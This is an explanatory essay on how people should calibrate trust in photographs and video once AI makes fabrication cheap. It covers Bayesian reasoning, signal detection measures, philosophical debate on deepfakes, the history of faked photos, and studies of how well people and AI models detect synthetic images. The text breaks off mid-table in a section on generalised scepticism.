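# How people calibrate trust in evidence once fabrication is cheap

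## What trust in evidence rests on, and what cheap fabrication changes

People learn most of what they know about distant events from photographs, recordings and other people's accounts, and each time they have to judge whether to believe them. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how often that kind of evidence turns out to be authentic. Someone who feels 90% sure that each picture on a certain news site is authentic is well calibrated if about nine in ten are, and trusts the pictures too much if only six in ten are.

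For most of the history of photography, making a convincing fake took much more skill, equipment and time than taking a real picture. People formed their habits of belief around that difference, which artificial intelligence (AI) has largely removed. Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. More broadly, an item is fabricated if someone made or altered it, with or without AI, to show something that did not happen, and authentic if not.

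### Why a photograph counts as evidence

A photograph of a collapsed bridge is evidence that the bridge collapsed because such a photograph is far more likely to exist if the bridge fell than if it still stands. Sharpness and vividness matter only so far as they bear on that comparison. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how new information should change a belief, turns the comparison into arithmetic. It is simplest in odds, where a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9:

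odds after seeing the photo = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the photo would exist if the event happened, divided by the chance that it would exist if the event did not.

Suppose a rumour says that a mayor took a cash bribe, and a reader who has seen no photo thinks there is a 10% chance that the rumour is true. If the mayor did take the bribe, there is a 50% chance that somebody photographed it and posted the photo. A photo then appears. How much the reader should raise the 10% estimate depends on how likely such a photo would be to appear if the mayor had taken no bribe.

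| Chance of a photo if no bribe took place | Likelihood ratio | Photos per 1,000 such rumours: real bribe / no bribe | Belief after seeing the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 50 / about 1 | 98% |
| 5% | 10 | 50 / 45 | 53% |
| 25% | 2 | 50 / 225 | 18% |

Every row has 50 photos of real bribes. Only the number of fakes grows, and that reduces an authentic photograph from near-proof to a weak hint. Most of the drop comes between the first row and the second, while fakes are still uncommon.

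The photo in the last row still nearly doubles the reader's belief. It would become worthless only at a ratio of 1, where a photo is as likely without the event as with it. The result also depends on the reader's starting belief. A reader who began at 50% would end at 67% in the last row and 91% in the middle one.

### Authentic files and true claims

Whether a file is authentic is a separate question from whether the claim attached to it is true. An authentic photo of a flood in one city can circulate with a caption naming another. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, points out that cropping someone out of a group portrait invites the false conclusion that they were absent. Even an uncropped, correctly labelled picture can mislead. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up colour film and its processing to render white skin accurately, so darker faces were often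 lost in shadow.

Abraham Zapruder's 1963 film of the Kennedy assassination is authentic, and it settled many conflicts among eyewitnesses. But Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, cites a theory by the journalist Max Holland that the film also misled the official investigation. Holland's theory is that the first shot came before Zapruder started the camera, and that investigators mistakenly tried to fit all three shots into the footage.

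The denominator of the likelihood ratio therefore includes fabricated files, staged scenes, and old pictures with new captions. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points in the middle row of the table came from authentic pictures with false captions. Even a perfect detector of fabricated files would remove only the other 3 points, raising the ratio from 10 to 25 and belief from 53% to about 74%.

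### Two ways to be wrong

A judge of evidence can call an authentic item fake (false rejection) or accept a fabricated item as authentic (false acceptance). Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure a judge's skill and bias separately. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the judge tells fabricated items from authentic ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The criterion (c) measures bias. When "fake" is the signal to be detected, a negative c means the judge leans towards answering "fake", and a positive c means the judge leans towards "real".

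Both numbers are calculated from two observed rates: H, the share of fabricated items that the judge calls fake, and F, the share of authentic items that the judge calls fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

One judge calls 80% of fabricated pictures and 20% of authentic ones fake, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.68 and a response bias (c) of 0. A more suspicious judge calls 93% of fabricated pictures and 42% of authentic ones fake, which again gives a d′ of about 1.68, but a c of −0.64. The second judge would look much better on a test made up only of fakes, though the two are equally good at telling fabricated pictures from authentic ones.

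Outside a test, the results also depend on the base rate, the share of items of that kind that are fabricated. Among 1,000 pictures of which 20 are fabricated, the first judge accepts 4 fakes and rejects 196 authentic pictures. The second accepts one or two fakes and rejects about 412 authentic pictures. Someone who gave every picture a 98% chance of being authentic without examining any would have perfectly calibrated trust but no sensitivity.

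The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, borrow an example from biology. Some flowers have no pollen but look like flowers that do. If landing on a mimic wastes only a moment, pollinators do well to keep visiting even when most of the flowers are mimics. But if the mimics eat insects, even a few make avoidance the better policy. Similarly, an editor weighing a picture that could end a career and a reader enjoying a picture of a large pumpkin can reasonably set different criteria at the same base rate of fakes.

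### Fallis: videos carry less information

Philosophers disagree about what easy fabrication damages and how much. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, gave the argument closest to the arithmetic above in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). As Atencia-Linares and Artiga explain it, a signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. It carries more information as the ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, rises.

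Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that mimic venomous ones. Predators avoid the stripes of the venomous coral snake, and some harmless species have evolved similar stripes. The more mimics there are, the less information the stripes carry about venom, even if coral snakes themselves don't change. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported the same reasoning in terms of cost: people trust video partly because faking it has been slow and expensive, and video carries less information once faking it is cheap.

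On this view, deepfakes do harm beyond causing false beliefs. In an interview with Northeastern University, Fallis also asked whether they keep people from acquiring true beliefs, and whether the true beliefs people do acquire are justified well enough to count as knowledge.

The snake example suggests judging the threat from fakes by counting the mimics that already exist, but Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, doubts that this is enough. Harris imagines an authentic video of a politician using a slur, released when no relevant deepfake exists. The politician's opponents had been about to make one, but dropped the plan when the real video surfaced. The absence of fakes is little reassurance here, because a viewer could so easily have seen one instead. The ability to make fakes is also the wrong measure, because people have always been able to lie and testimony still conveys knowledge. Besides,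 a video of a politician uttering a slur is more open to doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, though both are equally easy to fake.

Harris concludes that the relevant measure is how probable fakes are in a given setting. This fits the Bayesian picture, where the denominator is a probability. It also means that video has no single level of trustworthiness, because the chance of a fake depends on who would want footage of that particular scene, and when.

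*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies a stricter standard, based on a thought experiment about a driver who looks at the one real barn in a district of painted barn fronts. The driver's belief is true but could easily have been false, so many philosophers deny that it is knowledge. By the same reasoning, a single sophisticated deepfake that a person might easily have watched can make beliefs from video unsafe in this sense, even when nearly all of them are true. The graded measure is more useful for deciding how much to believe, because one very good fake among a million videos barely changes a likelihood ratio. The stricter standard would also let one practised liar undermine most of what a town's people learn from each other.

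### Rini: recordings keep testimony honest

Regina Rini is concerned with what people tell each other when no recording is involved. Most knowledge comes from testimony, and Rini argues that recordings have served as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony in two ways. The first is acute correction. For months, Richard Nixon and his aides denied that he had any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up. Then, in 1974, the public heard a June 1972 tape of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

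The second way, which Rini thinks matters more, is passive regulation, in which people speak more carefully about public events because somebody may have recorded them. Her example is James Comey, the FBI director whom Donald Trump dismissed in 2017. When Comey described their conversations, Trump hinted that tapes might contradict him. No tapes appeared, and many observers came to trust Comey more, since he knew that Nixon had recorded White House conversations and so had good reason to tell the truth.

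Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which a damaging recording surfaces and its subject dismisses it as a deepfake. Other writers call what a liar gains from such a denial the "liar's dividend". After enough of these crises, people would stop treating recordings as something like perception and start treating them as something like testimony.

She explains the difference with a painting of the temple at Agrigento that struck her as wrong when she saw it in Berlin. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view. A painting is only as reliable as its painter, whereas viewers have treated a photograph as a way of seeing the thing itself. If recordings were trusted no more than paintings, people could no longer use them to check what someone says, because each recording would itself be just another person's claim.

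Rini's argument goes further than Fallis's. If witnesses stop fearing that a recording will contradict them, false statements become more common, and the likelihood ratio of an ordinary spoken report falls along with that of video. But the evidence for this is thin. Rini offers well-chosen cases but no measurements, says only that she suspects lying has declined since recording became widespread, and describes her predictions about the crises as "speculative and somewhat vague".

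### Habgood-Coote: trust in people was there all along

Drawing on work by the philosophers Dominic Lopes and Sanford Goldberg, Habgood-Coote argues that trusting recordings has always involved trusting people, and so rejects Rini's starting point. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even though they take no particular person's word for the temperature. The same is true of cameras. News photographs deserved belief because newsrooms treated manipulation as misconduct and punished it, and this remained true after digital editing made manipulation easy.

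On this view, deepfakes break rules that people were already breaking with selective editing, false captions and altered playback speed, and they somewhat lower the standing of video as evidence. Habgood-Coote accepts this part of Fallis's conclusion but denies that it amounts to losing touch with a common reality. Testimony also may not need a single privileged outside check, since people can test several sources against one another.

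Atencia-Linares and Artiga reach a similar verdict from biology. They list four things that keep animal signals mostly honest, and find each of them in photography:

- sender and receiver often want the same thing, as when a family makes an album;
- some signals are hard to fake because of how the body, or the camera, works;
- faking costs more than honesty;
- others punish cheats.

In 2022 they could add that a convincing deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of good footage of the target. A year later, Habgood-Coote found most deepfakes clumsy. Both descriptions are now out of date. Software can generate video from a short text prompt and clone a voice from a few samples, so the third safeguard is mostly gone and the second protects far less than it did. Common interest and punishment remain, and both are social, so the biological argument now rests on much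 the same basis as Habgood-Coote's.

### What the history of faked photographs shows

Photographic fakery is nearly as old as photography, and both sides cite that history. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historians Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher, gives the fuller account. Early negatives could not capture both land and sky in one exposure, so nineteenth-century photographers printed the two from separate exposures and often reused the same sky in other pictures. By the 1850s exhibitions included retouched portraits, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out.

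William Mumler sold portraits that used multiple exposure to make the dead appear beside the living. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985, a magazine put a doctored photograph of a flying saucer on its cover and announced that digital retouching was the end of photographic evidence.

Some early photographic fakes were political. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, Eugène Appert sold pictures of the communards' atrocities, with dates and the names of the people shown. He had photographed the empty streets, posed actors separately, pasted communards' heads on the actors' bodies and painted over the joins. Some of these fabricated pictures showed killings that had really happened, so a fake can also illustrate a true claim. Film was faked too, with toy boats standing in for warships in some footage of naval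 battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898.

Late nineteenth-century newspapers routinely altered pictures. One writer on photography claimed in 1884 that every photograph was altered in some way before publication, and in 1898 an editor said that everybody faked. As late as the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* ran "composographs", which were staged and assembled scenes from current scandals.

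In Tucher's account, reporters of the 1880s freely invented colourful detail, but by the late 1890s they had built a professional identity around fact and turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers then did the same, and documentary photography earned a trust it had not had before.

This is good evidence against the idea that widespread fabrication must ruin a medium permanently. Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who thinks deepfakes make video useless as a source of knowledge must explain why the fakery of the 1890s did not do the same to photographs. The record shows how often people made fakes, but it is weaker evidence of what viewers believed. Habgood-Coote concedes that nobody knows whether Appert's customers took the montages for genuine.

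Rini anticipated the objection and raised two cases herself. One is Stalin's retouchers, who removed disgraced comrades from group photographs one after another. The other is the photographs of fairies that two girls took in Yorkshire and that Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for in 1920. Technicians at Kodak saw no signs of faking in the negatives but refused to certify them. The negatives showed no signs because the girls had drawn the fairies on card and posed them in front of the lens, as they admitted sixty years later. The case also supports the argument in Sorell (2022), *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, that a fake's believability does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. Conan Doyle had considered whether the fairies were cardboard, but dismissed the idea because of one girl's frank nature and poor drawings of fairies.

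Rini gives four reasons why deepfakes might do what retouching did not:

1. Moving pictures with sound grip people more than stills do.
2. A forger can now answer a challenge. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, noting that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists found two videos from different angles, which carried weight because nobody could have forged both overnight.
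3. Forgers can mass-produce fakes until people stop trying to sort them.
4. Video has been propping up photographs. When a still looks suspicious, critics ask for the footage, so the survival of trust in photographs after Photoshop may show only that video was still there to check them.

History weakens the first reason a little, since the toy boats show that moving pictures were never immune to fakery. It leaves the second and third almost untouched, because both concern the cost of faking. Appert needed actors, streets and a paintbrush for every scene, and could not have produced a second angle by the next morning. In the mayor's case, two independent photos with a ratio of 10 each would have a combined ratio of 100 and raise belief to 92%. But if whoever forged the first photo can make the second with no extra effort, the second adds almost no evidence. The fourth reason is hard to test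 against history, because cheap and convincing fake video has no precedent.

The newspapers' recovery also depended on editors being able to dismiss a photographer who faked pictures, and on rivals being able to shame a paper that printed them. Someone who posts a fabrication from an anonymous account doesn't risk a job or a reputation in the same way. Trust in recordings should therefore hold up best where a known person or organisation answers for them, and fall furthest where nobody does. Rini fears a world in which a recording is only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made it. Habgood-Coote comes close to replying that people have lived in that world since the 1840s, and that for part of that time they managed it well.

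## How well people and software tell fabricated material from real

When no known person or organisation vouches for a picture, a viewer has little to judge it by except the picture itself. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier results) by Diel and colleagues, pooled experiments from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The participants tried to tell authentic material from deepfakes, defined broadly to include AI-written text. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

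| Medium | Average accuracy | Uncertainty interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% | 15 |
| All media | 56% | 49% to 62% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people do no better than chance. This is weaker than a finding that nobody can tell fabricated material from real, because all the averages are above 50% and the intervals are wide. They are wide partly because some media have few results, and probably also because results vary so much between experiments. Accuracy ranges from 49% to 85% in the individual experiments described below.

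People also lean towards judging material real, a bias that average accuracy doesn't show. Diel and colleagues estimate that people detect only 39% of deepfakes. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people judged images, video and audio in conditions meant to resemble a news feed. They recognised 38.8% of the synthetic items and 64.6% of the authentic ones. Those rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.09, which is close to none, and a criterion (c) of about +0.33, a lean towards "real". People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than those who said they knew nothing. Participants saw no captions or comments and could not look up sources, so the test measured perception alone.

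Diel and colleagues searched for papers in June and October 2024, so their results concern fakes older than the image and video generators now in use.

### Photographs that people submit as evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used newer generators and more practical pictures, the kind people send to insurers and online shops to support a claim. These show things like dented cars, spoiled food, cracked screens and receipts. They collected 200 authentic photos in ten categories. An AI model wrote a description of each photo, and six image generators each turned every description into a picture, producing 1,200 fakes. They call the whole set SLED-1400.

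The study recruited 136 adults without selecting for forensic training. Each judged ten authentic and ten fabricated pictures, one at a time and without zooming in, and knew that some were AI-generated. Participants could answer "unsure" but did so only 5% of the time, and the figures below exclude those answers.

Participants caught 65.4% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the authentic photos. That is a sensitivity of about 0.76 with almost no lean either way. The generator made a large difference:

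| Generator | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% |

Participants could tell the two strongest generators' images from real photos slightly better than chance, but not well enough to be of much use. Tan and colleagues call these results indistinguishable from chance because participants caught about half the fakes, as random guessing would. But random guessing would also reject half the authentic photos, and participants rejected only 36%. They were about 1.4 times as likely to call a picture from Gemini-3-Pro-Image fake as they were to call a real photo fake.

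Participants were also more suspicious of some kinds of pictures than others. They called 51% of authentic receipts fake and missed 29% of the fabricated ones. For damaged electronics, they called 31% of authentic photos fake and missed 43% of the fabricated ones. Across the ten categories, participants tended to miss fewer fakes where they called more authentic photos fake, which suggests that their threshold for calling a picture fake varied by category.

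People who mistook a real receipt for a fake cited creases, warped paper and crooked text in their written reasons, all of which are normal on till receipts. Telling them to look harder at the details would probably not have helped, because they were already treating ordinary details as faults.

Slower answers were not more accurate either. Accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. The most likely explanation is that people spend longer on pictures they cannot decide about, so the comparison does not show that thinking longer made anyone less accurate.

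### Why people did much better on portraits

Participants did far better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), answering correctly 85% of the time. Starting in August 2025, more than 1,600 adults judged 20 portraits each, half of them authentic photographs and half generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed the data for 1,667 participants. Accuracy was about 88% for people in their twenties and thirties, 81% in their forties, 72% in their fifties and 66% in their sixties. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the pictures apart, fell with age, but the criterion stayed near zero, so older people were no more trusting or suspicious than younger ones. The type of screen may explain part of the decline, since accuracy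 fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users but by 0.23 points among computer users.

The 20-point gap between this test and SLED-1400 comes partly from who took part. Volunteers found the portrait test through online communities and social media, and 78% of them were under 40. Giving the five age groups equal weight would lower the average to about 79%.

Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the task. Participants in the portrait test first practised on four pictures and learned the answers. They then judged only portraits, with the fakes coming from the July 2025 versions of two generators. By chance, both research teams also tested the same AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, so its results can be compared across the two tests. With authentic and fabricated pictures weighted equally, its accuracy was 66% on the evidence photos and 87% on the portraits.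 The human averages were 65% and 85%. The model, like the people, saw labelled examples only in the portrait test, so the higher portrait scores could reflect easier pictures, better preparation or both.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that people may be learning to recognise synthetic pictures as they see more of them, but they cannot test this with their data.

Real and fake portraits are not always easy to tell apart. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took real faces from the same public collection as Kim and Kim, but made the fakes with an older generator, StyleGAN2. Their 2,203 students scored 49%. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used real faces from that collection and fakes from Adobe Firefly, showing each face for 2.75 seconds. Their participants, aged 18 to 30, scored 65%.

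StyleGAN2, the oldest of these generators, fooled people most, so newer fakes are not always harder to detect. It was trained only on faces, and researchers have found that people judge faces from generators of its type to be real more often than photographs of actual people, an effect called AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites an explanation from Miller and colleagues that the synthetic faces mislead people because they seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones.

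People still sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be more real than photographs, but this effect, called hyperrealism, seems to depend on the generator. In November 2026, the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* described an experiment in which 126 adults rated 40 AI-generated faces as more real than 40 photographs. The effect was stronger in older adults. But Ivory and colleagues found no such effect with Firefly, whose faces participants judged real 43% of the time, compared with 74% for photographs.

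*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found no hyperrealism in cloned voices. Experiments disagree about whether voices are harder to judge than faces. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, accuracy was higher for audio (54%) than for images of human faces (47%). Ivory and colleagues found that voices were harder. They tested the same participants on faces and on a mix of real voices and clones made with a commercial tool. Participants scored 54% on voices, with a sensitivity of 0.20, compared with 0.85 for faces. Their scores on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores on voices. Someone who is good at spotting fake profile pictures may therefore be no better than others at recognizing a cloned voice on the phone.

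### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

The SLED-1400 rates show how much an untrained person's verdict should change anyone's mind. Participants judged 65.4% of the fakes and 35.8% of the authentic photos to be fake. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, slightly lower than that of the weakest photograph in the bribery example. The table applies the same rates to sets of 1,000 photos with different proportions of fakes.

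| Photos that are fake | Fakes called fake | Authentic photos called fake | Photos called fake that are authentic | Photos called real that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 354 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 65 | 322 | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 327 | 179 | 35% | 35% |

If 10% of the photos are fake, a "fake" verdict raises the chance that a particular photo is fake from 10% to only 17%. Acting on every verdict would produce 357 errors per 1,000 photos: 322 false rejections and 35 false acceptances. Accepting every photo would produce 100 errors. An insurer who loses far more from a false claim than from an unnecessary inquiry might still use a "fake" verdict as a reason to ask for more evidence. A photo judged "fake" is more likely fake than authentic only if more than about 35% of all the photos are fake.

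This calculation assumes that people's error rates stay the same when fakes become rarer or more common. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested a similar assumption in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*. They showed each of 1,006 people 20 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. For some participants 4 of the 20 were fabricated, and for others 16 were. The researchers didn't tell participants how many fakes to expect or give them feedback during the test.

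The base rate barely affected overall accuracy, but it changed the balance between the two kinds of error. Participants who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on authentic speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. They were less inclined to say "fake" when fakes were common, which is the opposite of what a calibrated judge would do. Groh and colleagues suggest that people hold back because they do not expect so many fakes. The shifts are too small to change the arithmetic above much, but they mean that exposure alone does not make people adjust to a new base rate.

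These tests also differ from ordinary life because they ask people to look for fakes. In a separate experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the authentic ones. Other people, who had been asked directly about videos made in the same way, called 72% of the deepfakes and 14% of the authentic videos fabricated. The likelihood ratio is a little over 5 in both cases, so spontaneous suspicion was about as informative as a direct answer, but it came up less than half as often. Some people may have had doubts they did not write down.

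People told real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately when they could see and hear the speaker. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy was 57% for transcripts and 86% for video with sound, so people relied more on how a politician spoke than on what he said. Better synthetic speech weakens that advantage. In the second experiment, people caught 83% of the deepfakes voiced by an actor imitating the politician and 72% of those voiced by software.

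In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed each participant only one video, so nobody could compare it with others. Of those who saw a fully synthetic version of a science lesson, made with 2023 tools, 54% said it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the unaltered recording, 14% said it had been digitally altered, 39% did not know, and fewer than half said it was unaltered.

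### Software on the same pictures

Tan and colleagues gave all 1,400 evidence pictures to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. None rejected any of the 200 authentic photos, but each caught only 32% to 58% of the fakes. On average, they caught 6% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

These models called 100% of the authentic photos real, but also 94% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A "fake" verdict from one of them is therefore strong evidence of fabrication, but a "real" verdict is weak evidence of authenticity, and almost none for a picture that might have come from that generator.

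Even so, the average model would be more useful than an untrained person where fakes are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 photos were fake, it would catch 44 of them and, at the rates in this test, reject no authentic photos. About 6% of the photos it accepted would be fake, the same share as for the human participants, but they would also reject 322 authentic photos. The model's perfect record on authentic photos may overstate its accuracy, because a model that wrongly rejected 1% of them could easily get through 200 without a mistake. If only 1% of the photos were fake, that error rate would make most of its "fake" verdicts wrong.

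Software built specifically to detect synthetic images did worse. The three detectors that Tan and colleagues tested caught 0%, about 1% and 9% of the fakes in SLED-1400. The one that caught about 1% appears to be the same detector that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had found 97% accurate on StyleGAN2 faces, since both teams credit a detector to Wang and colleagues. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, so high accuracy on those generators is weak evidence of accuracy on a new one.

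Detectors can also misclassify authentic videos as fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested a video detector on clips from a collection outside its training data. It caught 83% of the deepfakes but also labeled 86% of the authentic videos fake. Its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 63% for 1,901 students who watched the same videos.

General-purpose models have improved since then. Kim and colleagues tested 19 of them on the portraits, 14 in June 2026 and five more released by July. The best of the June models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 fakes. Sol's sensitivity was 3.13 and Fable's was 3.41, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties. The researchers note that the portraits had been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them.

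The models' criteria for calling an image fake varied far more than people's, from −1.10 to +1.45. At one extreme, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 68% of the authentic photographs fake. At the other, Llama 4 Maverick labeled nearly all of them real, but identified only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as fake.

For someone who has to act on the answer, a detector's criterion (how readily it calls a picture fake) can matter more than its sensitivity (how well it separates fake from real). Claude Fable 5 separated the pictures better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it called 15 of the 66 authentic photographs fake, while GPT-5.6 Sol called one fake. If 10% of a batch of similar portraits were fake, about 67% of the pictures that Claude Fable 5 called fake would be authentic, compared with about 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is rough because it rests on a single error.

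A user cannot measure a model's criterion once and correct for it, because the model's answers are unstable. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times, each time starting with a different set of four labelled examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. Some of these changes came from the examples and some from random variation between runs.

### Combining people and models

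Two judges are more useful than one only if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues measured this by correlating the judges' successes and failures picture by picture, where 0 means one judge's success doesn't help predict the other's and 1 means they succeed and fail on the same pictures. The correlation was weak between people and any one model (0.26 to 0.34) but strong between models (0.66 to 0.84), even though three different companies built them.

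All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about 10%. Agreement among several models is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The same problem affects AI reviewers of AI work.

People sometimes judged correctly because they asked whether a scene made sense. One fake showed burnt toast neatly served beside fresh diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would plate inedible food that way. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited natural textures and lighting.

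Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. On another 15.2% both majorities were wrong, so no vote between them could have helped. The first two figures are upper limits on what combining people and models could gain, because someone who faces a disagreement does not know which side is right. Rejecting every photo that either a person or a model calls fake would catch more fakes, but it would still reject every real photo that people wrongly call fake. A more sensible rule for these models would be to give great weight to "fake" and treat "real" as inconclusive.

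The models' explanations are little help in settling a disagreement. In the portrait test, models often cited skin that looked too smooth. When they did, they were 24 percentage points more accurate than usual on fakes and 78 points less accurate on authentic photographs. They mostly gave this reason when they answered "AI", whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Whether confidence is a guide

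Participants in SLED-1400 were right more often when they felt surer, but they overestimated how often they were right. Accuracy rose from about 30% when they chose 2 on a seven-point confidence scale to 82% when they chose 7, which meant completely certain. Their average rating was 5.2, which the researchers converted to feeling about 85% sure, but they were right 65% of the time.

Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University (ANU) found that people are similarly overconfident about spotting AI-generated faces. They removed pictures with obvious flaws and tested 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), people with average ability did only slightly better than chance and super-recognisers did slightly better than them, yet participants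 were consistently confident. Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, thinks many people base their confidence on faces from popular tools, which are less realistic than the best AI-generated faces.

Confidence also carries over between tasks even when skill does not. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, people who felt sure about faces tended to feel sure about voices, and one confidence rating explained 66% of the variation in the other. Participants had some sense of which of their answers about faces were right, but no such sense for voices, where by one measure greater confidence was weakly associated with wrong answers.

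Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy for the models in SLED-1400 than for people. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it gave 7. Yet when Tan and colleagues combined each answer with its confidence rating to rank photos by how likely they were to be fake, three of the four models separated fakes from authentic photos more reliably than people did. The models' final answers left out some of this information, and a different threshold for calling a photo fake would have made better use of it. The July 2026 models in the portrait test were much better calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

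### What training can add

Diel and colleagues found that people averaged 65% accuracy with help such as training with feedback or support from AI, and the interval, 55% to 74%, excludes chance. However, higher accuracy on fakes can simply reflect people being more suspicious. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on synthetic faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

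Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested whether training could improve judgments without that drawback. Thirty-two United States government intelligence analysts each judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute session on the typical faults of AI images, and then judged 40 more. The session covered implausible anatomy, waxy textures, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. It also included authentic photos with compression and focus faults, so that analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI.

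The analysts' sensitivity rose by 0.36. Their criterion moved by −0.12, slightly towards "fake", a change small enough to be chance.

Kamali and colleagues also report a gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy, and of 14 points on authentic photos, but their calculation does not support those two figures. Half the analysts saw one set of pictures before the training session and a second set after it, and the other half saw the sets in reverse order. The researchers took the difference between the two groups' changes as the effect of training. If training helped both groups equally, its effect cancels out of that difference, leaving only the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Averaging the two groups' changes in the published results gives a gain of 5 or 6 points overall, with about 8 on fakes and 3 on authentic photos. These gains are consistent with the changes in sensitivity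 and criterion.

The corrected result is still better than Chen and colleagues' because accuracy on authentic photos did not fall. But the analysts took the second test immediately after the session, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted. The fakes also came from generators available by 2024.

Training also made only a modest practical difference. Before training, the analysts called about 78% of the fakes and 36% of the authentic photos fake, so a fake was roughly 2.2 times as likely as an authentic photo to be called fake. After training, this likelihood ratio was about 2.6. If 10% of the photos they saw were fake, the share of their "fake" verdicts that were wrong would drop from about 81% to 78%.

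## How doubt about fakes spreads to real photos and videos

The half-hour session made the intelligence analysts slightly better at telling fakes from authentic photos without making them much more suspicious. Simple warnings that convincing fakes exist often cause generalised scepticism, in which people believe less of everything they see but get no better at telling authentic items from fabricated ones.

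### Why a test needs authentic items

Suppose people catch 65% of fakes and wrongly reject 35% of authentic photos, roughly the rates for untrained people judging photos submitted as evidence. After a lesson, they catch 75% of the fakes. Either of the last two rows below could describe the lesson's effect.

| | Fakes called fake | Authentic pictures called fake | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Errors per 1,000 pictures if 10% are fake |
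|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 65% | 35% | 0.76 | 0 | 350 |
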